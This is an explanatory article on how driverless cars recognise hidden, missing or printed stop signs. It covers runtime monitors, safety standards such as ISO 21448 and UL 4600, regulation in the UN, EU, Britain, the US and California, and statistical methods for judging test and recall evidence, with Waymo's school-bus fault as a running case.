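Remote assistants could not handle every alarm. If all 4,488 Waymos in the recent recalls raised six false alarms a minute, the company's 70 or so remote assistants would receive nearly 27,000 requests a minute.

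Real anomalies are also rare. Suppose that a car meets one misleading sign in every 100 hours of driving. A monitor that checks the scene twice a second, with a 5% false positive rate, would raise about 36,000 false alarms in that time. Even if it caught the misleading sign, a reviewer would have to go through thousands of ordinary scenes to find it.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one an hour if the errors were independent ($7{,}200 \times 0.05^3 = 0.9$). But a building that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more until the car has passed it. The rule would also make the monitor miss more real anomalies. If it flags only 12% of billboard frames, as GPT-4o did, the chance that three given frames all raise an alarm is 0.17%, again assuming independence.

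A slower model can filter the alarms instead. In a text-only test about air taxis, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-4 classified 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones as needing a safety response. If a car raised six false alarms a minute and a model wrongly confirmed 10% of them, 36 an hour would remain. But checking six alarms a minute at 18.9 seconds each would take 113 seconds of processing per minute of driving, so the car would need at least two copies of the model running at once.

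A 5% rate may be useful if an alarm only saves the recording for engineers to study later, because it leaves them with 95% less footage. But if an alarm makes the car brake, even one false alarm an hour is probably too many.

### What an alarm should trigger

If the car stops whenever an alarm sounds, it will still stop wrongly when the alarm is for a sign on a billboard. In the 2023 simulation, a monitor that detected every billboard and then stopped the car would not have prevented any of the stops in junctions and on freeways.

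How the car should respond depends on what is unusual about the scene. If the sign is only a picture, the car should keep going. If a real sign is missing or hidden, it should slow down and stop at the line. An alarm that only flags a scene as unusual can't help the planner choose between these actions. This is one reason to outline the unusual object, as Ronecker and colleagues did, although the planner also needs information about why the object is unusual.

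A monitor should need stronger evidence to cancel a stop than to slow the car. On routes with ordinary stop signs, the language model in the 2023 study raised false alarms on 9% of 309 observations, or about 28. If an alarm were enough to make the planner ignore a stop sign, some of those errors could make the car run a real one. The software should have independent evidence that the sign is a picture before it cancels a stop, such as a lidar measurement that places the sign on a billboard.

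Sinha and colleagues developed a planner that keeps several safe options open while the slow model works. It plans a normal route and several escape routes. The escape routes all begin with the same movements and separate only after the longest time the slow model should need to answer. When the fast monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle follows these shared movements. It can then take whichever escape route the slow model selects, or return to its normal route if the anomaly is harmless.

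In 500 simulated flights, a drone with the new planner always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that kept escape routes open but didn't account for the language model's response time succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for an escape route only after the model responded succeeded in 15%. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast monitor. The language model correctly classified it as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

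The method is harder to apply to a car because the safety guarantee depends on the vehicle having somewhere it can go and remain safe. A drone that has landed in an empty field meets that condition, as does a car in a lay-by, but a car stopped in a freeway lane does not. On a stretch with no hard shoulder, the safest option may be to keep moving with the traffic until the next exit.

The guarantee also requires the slow model to answer in time. The simulated flights allowed 1.5 seconds, which is half the average response time the researchers measured for GPT-3.5 and less than a tenth of GPT-4's. The researchers don't settle whether software could choose an escape route automatically if the answer is late. A car would need a default escape route for every road it uses, or it could be left waiting in traffic like the Waymos at San Francisco's dark signals.

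## What standards and regulators require for rare situations

Runtime monitors miss some misleading signs, so a developer has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Engineering standards describe how to decide this. The law determines whether anyone outside the company checks that decision before the car carries passengers.

### Hazards when nothing is broken

The car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault. For example, a detector can miss a stop sign behind a parked ambulance even when every part of the car is working as its designers intended.

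Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system and lead to hazardous behaviour even though nothing is broken. The parked ambulance is one, and the weakness it exposes is that the detector needs most of the sign in view. The weakness can also be in the specification, as it was when Waymo's cars waited at dark signals during the San Francisco power cut.

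The standard divides everything the car might meet into four areas.

| Area | Example | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known, not hazardous | A stop sign in full view on a dry day | Checks that software updates don't break it |
| Known, hazardous | A stop sign behind a parked ambulance | Changes the design, then tests again |
| Unknown, hazardous | A combination nobody has thought of, in which the car runs a stop sign | Searches for it |
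| Unknown, not hazardous | A combination nobody has thought of, which the car handles well | May come across it during the search |

The aim is to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Discovering a hazard only moves it from unknown to known, and engineers still have to fix it to make the car safer.

Developers can't list unknown hazards in advance, so they search for them through long drives on public roads, simulations that combine conditions at random, and reports from cars already in service. If the search stops finding new hazards, that is some evidence that few remain, but only for the conditions it covered. A team that tests only in winter, for example, would miss signs hidden by summer leaves.

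### One hidden stop sign, step by step

Suppose a developer applies ISO 21448 to a driverless car that travels at 30 miles per hour on city streets. The engineers first specify what the car should do (stop at every line that a stop sign governs), where it will drive, and which parts it relies on. They then assess the hazard. A car that misses the sign enters the junction at full speed with nobody inside who can brake, and a crash could kill someone. The engineers therefore set an acceptance criterion, such as a rate of junction crashes no higher than that of careful human drivers.

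Next, they look for causes. They can start from the detector's known weakness and list what would expose it, such as ambulances, delivery vans and hedges. They can also start from an ordinary event, such as bin-collection day, and work out which parts of the system it would affect. Simulated tests like Vassilev and colleagues' then show whether the car would recognise the sign too late to stop, as it would have in their ambulance test.

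That risk is too high, so the engineers change the design. The map can supply the stop line's position, and the planner can slow the car when a parked vehicle might be hiding a sign. Engineers can address some hazards by narrowing the operational design domain, but they can't do this for parked vans.

The engineers then test the new design with the ambulance at different distances from the sign, in rain and after dark. They should also leave the sign out of the map in some tests, because the car now depends on the map.

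After that, the engineers search for hazards they haven't thought of. Suppose a test car on an unscripted drive runs a stop sign hidden by a hedge. The hedge also hid the sign from the mapping car, so the sign isn't on the map and the change they made for the ambulance doesn't help. The hazard is now known, and the engineers go back to the design. They might survey the streets again in winter, when the hedge is bare.

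Once the known hazards meet the criterion and the developer has stopped finding new ones, it decides whether to release the car. The work continues after release because conditions change. For example, a growing tree can make a safe junction hazardous.

The weak point in this process is that nobody can directly measure the size of the unknown area. If there are thousands of rare hazards, each of which a car would meet once in several decades, fixing the few dozen that testers have found may barely change the total risk.

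### Safety cases and learned components

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists the many topics that the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must cover. Koopman was its main author. For each topic, the developer has to give an argument with evidence or explain why the topic doesn't apply. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for safety.

It does require safety performance indicators. Each one is a measurement attached to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold that would show the claim to be wrong. For example, a developer might claim that a car obeys a police officer until the officer releases it. A suitable indicator is how often the car leaves early after being stopped by hand signals. If the developer sets the threshold at one in 10,000 stops and the cars leave early at one in 1,000, the claim is false, even if nobody has crashed.

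A badly chosen indicator can miss the problem it is meant to detect. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues official papers on vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission test of two indicators on recorded drives with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Neither indicator would show that a car had run a stop sign at an empty junction.

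AMLAS, a method published by researchers at the University of York in 2021, applies the safety-case approach to a single learned component, such as a stop-sign detector. Its six stages cover the component's role in the car, safety requirements, data, training, testing, and installation in the finished system. At the data stage, the developer would have to show that the training images include enough partly hidden signs. The final tests must use images that the developer didn't use in training.

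ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers similar topics for AI in production road vehicles and links them to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard because it needs less agreement.

A developer could follow either document carefully and still have an unsafe car. Even a perfect detector can't find a stop sign that is no longer there, so the safety case for the whole vehicle must show which other part of the car would detect that it is missing.

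A company that writes its own safety case also has a motive to find it convincing. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who produced it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, which should make such mistakes less likely, but the assessor still depends on the company's evidence.

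All four documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### The law in late 2026

The United Nations has prepared two matching sets of rules, because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others don't. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the first is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to make it law.

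Gardner (2026) reports in *UN Automated Driving Regulation* that the global regulation was adopted on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185, the version for approval authorities, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

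Both versions require a safety case showing that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under Regulation 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, which should include a stop sign behind a van. Proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would leave each manufacturer to explain what it means by a competent and careful driver, so two companies could choose different standards.

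The UN rules mention instructions from "road safety agents", such as police officers. In April, Britain proposed guidance that would let a manufacturer rely on remote staff to handle some of these instructions, or allow the officer to drive the car (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A change request in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would instead make the driving system responsible for responding to the instructions as well as detecting them, and would delete the examples of remote help. The difference matters when an officer is holding back traffic and remote staff are too busy to answer.

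The UN regulation also restricts unreasonable disruption of traffic. This rule might apply to a car that keeps braking for a billboard, though the British guidance allows for normal delays such as waiting to turn.

**The European Union.** The EU has had its own rule for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, since 2022. Much like ISO 21448, it covers hazards that arise without a system fault, and it gives "false/missed detection" as an example. It also covers edge cases, which it describes as "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". Its definitions don't separately mention hidden or missing signs.

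The manufacturer has to document its safety concept, the scenarios it chose, and its evidence that the car respects traffic rules. Together, these documents are effectively a safety case, though they aren't called one. An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses them.

The EU has allowed driverless vehicles onto its market under a scheme that limits registrations to 1,500 of each type a year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took a step towards lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. Its tests for these cars include people or vehicles emerging from behind an obstruction, and the approval authority sets the pass mark. The cars may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour, so the tests provide little evidence of how well cars read signs at traffic speeds.

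In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A car that often ran stop signs would fail, but the Act doesn't define how low the risk must be. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

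The Act leaves the detailed evidence requirements, including any requirement for a safety case, to later regulations. The government plans to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with earlier pilots of passenger services. Under the Act, ministers must report publicly on how authorised vehicles perform, and inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which tests whether a car can recognise a stop sign. Federal law doesn't require a safety case. NHTSA helped write the UN rules, and its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each signatory is expected to begin adopting some or all of the global version, or to explain in writing why it can't.

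For now, the agency is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and that possible chapters include safety cases, work zones, emergency responders and remote assistance. These topics overlap heavily with Waymo's recent failures, but companies would be free to ignore the guidance.

California requires permits for driverless cars, and its DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, applicants must submit a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's readiness to operate it. They must also test cars for at least 50,000 miles in each phase, or heavy trucks for at least 500,000. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must still meet the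 separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission.

California's rules also cover some orders from people. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a duty to respond promptly when officials send a message telling cars to leave an area. Remote assistants must meet training standards and hold a driving licence. These rules wouldn't have covered the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, Texas.

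| Law | Status in late 2026 | Safety case | Reviewer before use | Published | Signs and signals named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Required | Approval authority | Not normally | Instructions from road safety agents |
| EU rule | In force, amended in March 2026 | Required in substance | Approval authority or technical service | Not normally | False and missed detections |
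| Britain's Act | Passed in 2024, full scheme planned for 2027 | Left to regulations | Government | Performance reports, rather than the case | Traffic infractions in general |
| US federal policy | Voluntary guidance under revision | Not required | None | Recall reports | None in binding rules |
| California's rules | Adopted in April 2026 | Required | DMV | Not normally | Officials' messages to leave an area |

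### Approval beforehand and recall afterwards

Where a car needs approval before it goes on the road, the manufacturer has to convince an authority that it is safe. US federal law lets the company put the car on the road without prior approval, and NHTSA must find evidence of a defect if it wants the company to change the car. The agency can demand documents, open an investigation, and order a recall if the company refuses to start one. The company can fight the order in court.

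A fault can count as a safety defect without affecting every car or causing a crash. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a vehicle can be defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use, and that what counts as significant depends on the circumstances. Regulators may therefore be able to act on rare failures, but the ruling gives developers no figure to aim for.

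Requiring approval beforehand can catch gaps in a developer's documentation. An assessor who asked how long a car keeps following an officer's order after losing sight of the officer might have found the fault behind the Austin crash before anyone was at risk. The developer would have had to write down its answer, and the assessor could have tested it.

Prior approval can miss rare failures because short tests seldom reveal them. Waymo linked 12 school-bus citations to faulty software over about seven weeks in 2025, while its fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If failures were spread evenly, a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 4% chance of including one. The true chance was probably higher because citations undercount violations, but the test could still easily have missed the problem. An assessor would have needed to stage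 an encounter with a stopped school bus.

An authority reviewing Waymo's software update might have missed this fault, since the company's own engineers found it only after release. Reviewing every update closely might also delay repairs.

Supporters of the US approach can point out that recalls respond to what cars do, so they can address problems that no one foresaw. Companies can send a fix to thousands of cars over the air. Recall reports are also public, so outsiders could learn the cause of the school-bus fault, which they could not have learned from a private safety case.

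This approach exposes the public to a fault before anyone corrects it. The company also has the best data and is usually the first to decide whether its cars have a defect. Repairs can be slow, as they were after the Austin crash, and a remedy may be inadequate, as NHTSA suspects in the school-bus case.

California combines the two approaches. It reviews a safety case before granting a permit, and the California DMV can later limit a company's fleet size or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars drive. This lets the DMV keep cars off freeways without waiting for a software fix or taking every car out of service. It used this power in November to bar Waymo from freeways.

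In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The state now lets officers cite such cars, and the citations should at least leave a record of missed signs that don't lead to a crash.

### No limit on missed signs

None of these standards or laws sets a maximum share of stop signs that a car may miss. The UN rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a UN meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

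The EU rule comes closest to setting a numerical safety limit. One of its annexes suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. Turning that target into a limit on missed stop signs would require knowing how many stop signs a car encounters in an hour, how often missing one kills someone, and how much of the total risk to allow for missed signs.

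A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that Regulation 185 also has requirements that authorities aren't told how to assess, and assessment instructions that match no requirement. Another British paper suggests considering rules for what a car does when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, which was the problem in the San Francisco power cut. Japan has pointed out that it is hard to find out why a single end-to-end network made a mistake. The UN group's final proposals for this second phase are due by January 2029.

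A limit that only set a maximum percentage of missed signs would be easy to meet, for example by leaving heavily hidden signs out of the test. A useful limit would also have to state how far from the junction the car must recognise the sign and how many of the test signs are partly hidden. It would need to be paired with a limit on unnecessary stops, because otherwise a developer could meet it with a car that brakes for anything that looks like a stop sign.

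## A safety argument for stop signs, worked through

No law or standard sets a limit on missed stop signs, so a developer must set and defend its own. The argument can start from the top claim that the car obeys every stop order that applies to it, and obeys other stop orders only where stopping is safe.

The second half rules out a car that brakes whenever it sees a red octagon. The developer also has to replace "every" with a number, because testing cannot prove that a car never fails.

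### A published safety case

Developers usually keep their safety cases private, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. SMIRK's radar tracks whatever is ahead. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

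SMIRK's top requirement is to brake "if and only if" it is about to hit a pedestrian, which covers both missed pedestrians and needless braking. The researchers allow the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The developer of a driverless car couldn't reuse the 7% limit, because SMIRK assists a driver who can still brake if the system misses someone.

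The operational design domain covers only a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed 34 documents, datasets and other items.

SMIRK also has an out-of-distribution detector. A second network compresses the part of the image that seems to contain a pedestrian, then rebuilds it. The network does this badly for images unlike those it was trained on, and if the error is too large, SMIRK doesn't brake. The researchers added this check to stop the car from braking for objects such as cones.

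Engineers who had not helped to develop the network then tested it on figures and shapes that were not in its training data.

| Measure | Network alone | With the out-of-distribution detector | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False detections per 1,000 images, within 80 metres | 2.1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |

The detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, and without it the system would have failed the requirement on false detections. But the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 210 to 2,972. The system still passed because its limit on misses was loose.

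The paper reports results separately for men, women and children. All 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 were images of the only adult man in the test data, a construction worker. The people in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so the detector probably rejected him because of his work clothes. A self-driving car with a similar filter might reject a road worker holding up a stop paddle.

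Publishing the case lets outsiders check it. One requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the network misses a pedestrian no more than once. In the results, the researchers applied a 97% threshold instead. With the out-of-distribution detector on, the system reached 97.7%, which meets the looser threshold but not the 99% requirement.

In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked at the first permitted moment every time, but the car still hit two people who had started 15 and 20 metres away, too close for it to stop. The evidence on false braking is limited, because the only other objects in the simulator were five plain shapes, such as cubes and cones. A stop-sign detector could pass a similar test that included no billboards.

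### Waymo's approach

Waymo has published its method for judging safety, but not a full safety case with all its evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets the top goal as "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo (2023) describes sorting hazards into layers for the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour and its operation in service. A dead camera would be an architectural hazard, driving off while a school bus is loading a behavioural one, and a backlog of questions for remote staff an operational one.

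Before each new software release goes to the whole fleet, a group from across Waymo compares the release's performance with targets set in advance and makes a recommendation to the company's Safety Board, according to Victor (2021). Setting targets in advance matters because a team that chooses them after seeing the results can always pass. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Waymo's Case Credibility Assessment as a check on whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy.

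Waymo (2025) announced that it had published the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether its system is ready for the road. In a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), the company acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make that decision.

The August 2025 software that made Waymos drive past school buses presumably went through this kind of review. If so, either no target covered how long a car stays stopped for a bus, or the tests didn't include the situation that exposed the fault. A general goal such as "absence of unreasonable risk" doesn't prevent this unless someone works out the specific claims it depends on.

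### Four claims about signs

For stop signs, the top claim divides into four narrower ones. Each needs evidence, a result that would refute it, and a limit on where the car may drive until the evidence exists.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it | Limit if evidence is lacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Missing signs:** the car stops where a stop sign has disappeared | Tests with the sign covered, some with the stop also deleted from the map | The car drives across a mapped stop line, or ignores a painted one, more often than the limit allows | Only recently surveyed streets |
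| **Hidden signs:** the car recognises the sign while it can still stop | Approaches past vans, hedges and people, on dry and wet roads, scored by distance | A common obstruction regularly makes the car too late | Lower speeds, or only streets whose stop signs someone has checked against the map |
| **Printed signs:** the car doesn't stop in moving traffic for a picture | Closed-road tests with shirts, billboards and trucks, mixed with real signs | The car stops in a live lane for a picture, or dismisses real signs, more often than the limits allow | No fast roads |
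| **Orders from people and school buses:** the car stops, and stays stopped until the order ends | Staged encounters with people and buses not in the training data, some with blocked views | The car leaves early more often than the limit allows | No driving near schools at pick-up times or where police direct traffic |

These claims aren't independent, because the car uses the same map for missing and hidden signs. Suppose that 1% of stop signs are hidden, the detector recognises 80% of those in time, and the map omits 1% of all signs. If the detector's and the map's errors were independent, one stop sign in 50,000 would be hidden, not recognised in time and missing from the map. But one hedge can hide a sign from both the car and the survey, and if the map omits 20% of hidden signs, the figure becomes one in 2,500. A developer claiming a rate below one in 10,000 would be wrong, even though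 the detector and the map each performed as measured.

The tests for printed signs should include real signs, because a filter that rejects pictures of signs can also reject orders to stop, as SMIRK's detector rejected the construction worker. The developer should report results separately for police officers, crossing guards and road workers, because a failure that affects only one group might not show in an average across all three.

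If the argument relies on remote assistance, it has to cover that assistance too. Koopman lists four things that have to go right. The car must ask for help when it needs it, the assistant must understand the situation, the assistant must have the time and the controls to resolve it, and the company must keep mistakes acceptably rare. If each went right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the process would fail about 4% of the time.

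A limit on where the car drives is useful only if the company can enforce it. The company can keep its cars off a street near a school at 3 p.m., but police officers often start directing traffic without telling anyone, so it can't block those streets in advance. If the company can't support its claim about hand signals, it may need to keep a trained driver in the car.

### What a clean test proves

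Suppose the limit for hidden signs is one failure in 10,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred encounters without a failure therefore support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. One failure raises the number needed to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

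These limits are far stricter than what detectors typically achieve. Qualcomm's reported miss ratio of 0.49% is 49 times the limit. Russell Ong of the data-labelling company iMerit told Tech Brew that many traditional car companies have learned that the standard is closer to 99.997% than 99.9%. That allows about one failure in 33,000 encounters, and demonstrating it would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

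A car that meets the limit can still easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a failure. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The developer therefore needs a car with a failure rate well below the limit, or a longer test that allows for a few failures.

The encounters also have to be with hidden signs. If 1% of stop signs are hidden, a car in ordinary driving would have to pass three million signs to encounter 30,000 hidden ones. Staged and simulated tests are much faster, but the developer then needs evidence that the car fails in them about as often as it does on real roads.

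Repeated visits to the same signs provide less evidence than visits to different signs. Suppose a fleet passes 300 hidden signs 100 times each without a failure. If the result depends mainly on where each hedge or pole stands, this is closer to 300 independent tests than 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

A software update raises a similar problem. Encounters from the old version are good evidence about the new one only if the developer can show that both behave the same way, for example by running the new software on the old recordings. The developer can use a recording to check whether the new software recognises a sign, but the recording is less useful once the car would have braked or steered differently.

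Evidence from design reviews and simulation can reduce the amount of driving needed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines earlier evidence with failure-free driving without overestimating safety. Suppose the developer is 90% confident before the road test that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the limit of one in 10,000, where a failure rate is hardest to rule out. About 8,300 encounters without a failure would then give 95% confidence that the car meets the limit.

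The reduction in required encounters depends entirely on that initial confidence. If the developer started at 50% instead, the same calculation would require about 33,000 clean encounters, slightly more than the simple rule requires. The 90% figure therefore needs its own evidence, and someone outside the company should check it.

### Situations nobody has logged

A developer can run these tests only for situations it has thought of. Under ISO 21448, the developer must also show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable "with sufficient confidence", according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* notes that the standard describes quantitative methods only in an informative annex.

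One method comes from codebreaking. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to the work of Good and Turing on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If a log has $n$ entries, and $f_1$ of them are of a kind that appears only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next entry will be of a new kind is

$$\hat{P}(\text{new}) = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a fleet logs 2,000 oddities at stop signs and sorts them into kinds, such as "sign behind a parked van" or "sign carried by a child". If 60 of those kinds appear only once, about 3% of future oddities will be of a kind not yet in the log.

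Hsu (2025) explains why this works in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*. If we remove one entry at a time from the log and look for its kind among the other 1,999, we find no match for exactly 60 of the 2,000 entries. Each of those 60 would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest of the log.

The 3% is only an estimate. A guarantee that holds for any possible mix of situations is much looser. Under one standard formula, the 95% upper bound is about 14%.

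A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks low is also likely to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will produce a new kind of failure, rather than just a new situation. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks. In tests on records of AI coding agents, it was tighter than the bounds from the standard Good-Turing method. Nobody seems to have applied it to stop signs yet.

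The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides situations into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), using data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement, which produced 78 categories. They estimated that with still finer categories, about 95% of real use would fall into categories with fewer than five examples.

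A developer could therefore lower its estimate by merging "sign behind a van" and "sign behind a hedge" into "hidden sign". The lower estimate would be misleading if the car handles signs behind vans well and signs behind hedges badly. The categories should separate situations that could make the car behave differently, and the developer should set them before counting.

New situations can cause most of the failures even when they are a small share of the log. Pal and colleagues split a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy in well-covered situations and its accuracy in poorly covered ones, each weighted by how often those situations occur. Suppose a car fails in 0.1% of familiar oddities and 10% of new ones. If 3% of the oddities are new, they cause about three-quarters of the car's failures.

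The method can't correct for unusual cases that never enter the log, such as when the car confidently stops for a printed sign and records the stop as ordinary. Reviewing a random sample of all stops would help find them.

Good-Turing is most useful as a warning that a search has barely started. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each one about once in 10 million miles, so that together they cause a failure every 1,000 miles. A million miles of testing would reveal about 950 of them, and fixing them all would only reduce the failure rate to one every 1,100 miles. Engineers could have seen the problem in the log, because about 90% of its entries would be hazards that appeared only once.

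*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when there are many rare triggering conditions like these, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much to be feasible. Speaking to Tech Brew, Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, similarly compared collecting every rare case to a game of Pokémon and argued that cars need to reason about situations they haven't seen. Such reasoning may well help, but a developer would still have to show that it works. The developer could estimate how often new situations occur to judge how much depends on that reasoning.

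### Testing a repair

The reasoning behind the 3/n rule can also show whether a recall repair worked. As of 20 November 2025, Waymos in Austin were committing an average of 1.5 school-bus violations a week, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. If violations occurred independently and at a steady rate $\lambda$ per week, the chance of seeing none in $w$ weeks would be

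$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda w}$$

With $\lambda = 1.5$, the chance of two weeks without a violation is 5%. If the cars drove as much and met as many buses as before, two such weeks would let us reject the idea that nothing had changed, at the usual 5% level.

Two weeks without a violation would not show that the repair was good. If violations had only halved, there would still be a 22% chance of two clean weeks. To show a reduction of at least 90%, Waymo would need to rule out a rate above 0.15 violations a week, which takes 20 clean weeks. One violation during the test would extend it to about 32 weeks.

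The company should set the length of the test and the target before the test starts. With no repair, there is a 26% chance that at least one of six successive fortnights would be clean, so a company that could choose its fortnight afterwards would often find a clean one.

Weeks are also a poor measure of exposure, because schools close for holidays and fleets grow. Counting stopped buses would be better. If Austin's Waymos met 500 a week, 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of 0.3%, and showing a 90% reduction would take 10,000 buses without a violation. Combining data from several cities could reach that number in less than 20 weeks, as long as the buses and traffic laws were similar enough.

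The repair may have helped, but Austin's actual record was too short and too mixed to show that it did. The published total rose from 19 violations on about 20 November to 23 or 24 in January. If about five of those eight weeks were school weeks, the old rate would have produced 7.5 more violations, and there were four or five. At the old rate, there would be a 13% chance of four or fewer violations and a 24% chance of five or fewer.

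On 5 December, Waymo claimed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. It had finished the update only eighteen days earlier, too recently for Austin's record to support the claim. Waymo may have had better evidence from other cities or from simulations.

A software recall needs this kind of test because installing an update on every car doesn't show that it fixed the problem. The engineers may have found just one of several causes. Koopman warns that retraining a system on a problem may not fix it, and he speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to remove. An update can also introduce a new fault, which is how the school-bus problem began. NHTSA opened its inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate almost a year after Waymo finished installing it. If the recall plan had included a target and a required number of buses, the agency could have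 had an answer much earlier.

### A good average and a repeated failure

Developers' best evidence is their overall crash record. In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, also claimed "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians, or a reduction of about 92%. These are the company's own figures, and they depend on how closely the roads and conditions in the human driving data match those where Waymo operates.

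An overall comparison like this is a common test for automated driving, called positive risk balance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that the system must reduce risk on average. The paper compares the system's injury rates with those of human drivers at each level of severity, leaving out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent.

The average matters when someone proposes taking the cars off the road. The suspension that Austin's school district requested would have run from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., a little over eight hours a day. If the 88% figure is right and applies to those trips, passengers who switched to human-driven cars would face about eight times the rate of serious-injury crashes. A developer can reasonably argue that a broad suspension might cause more injuries than it prevents.

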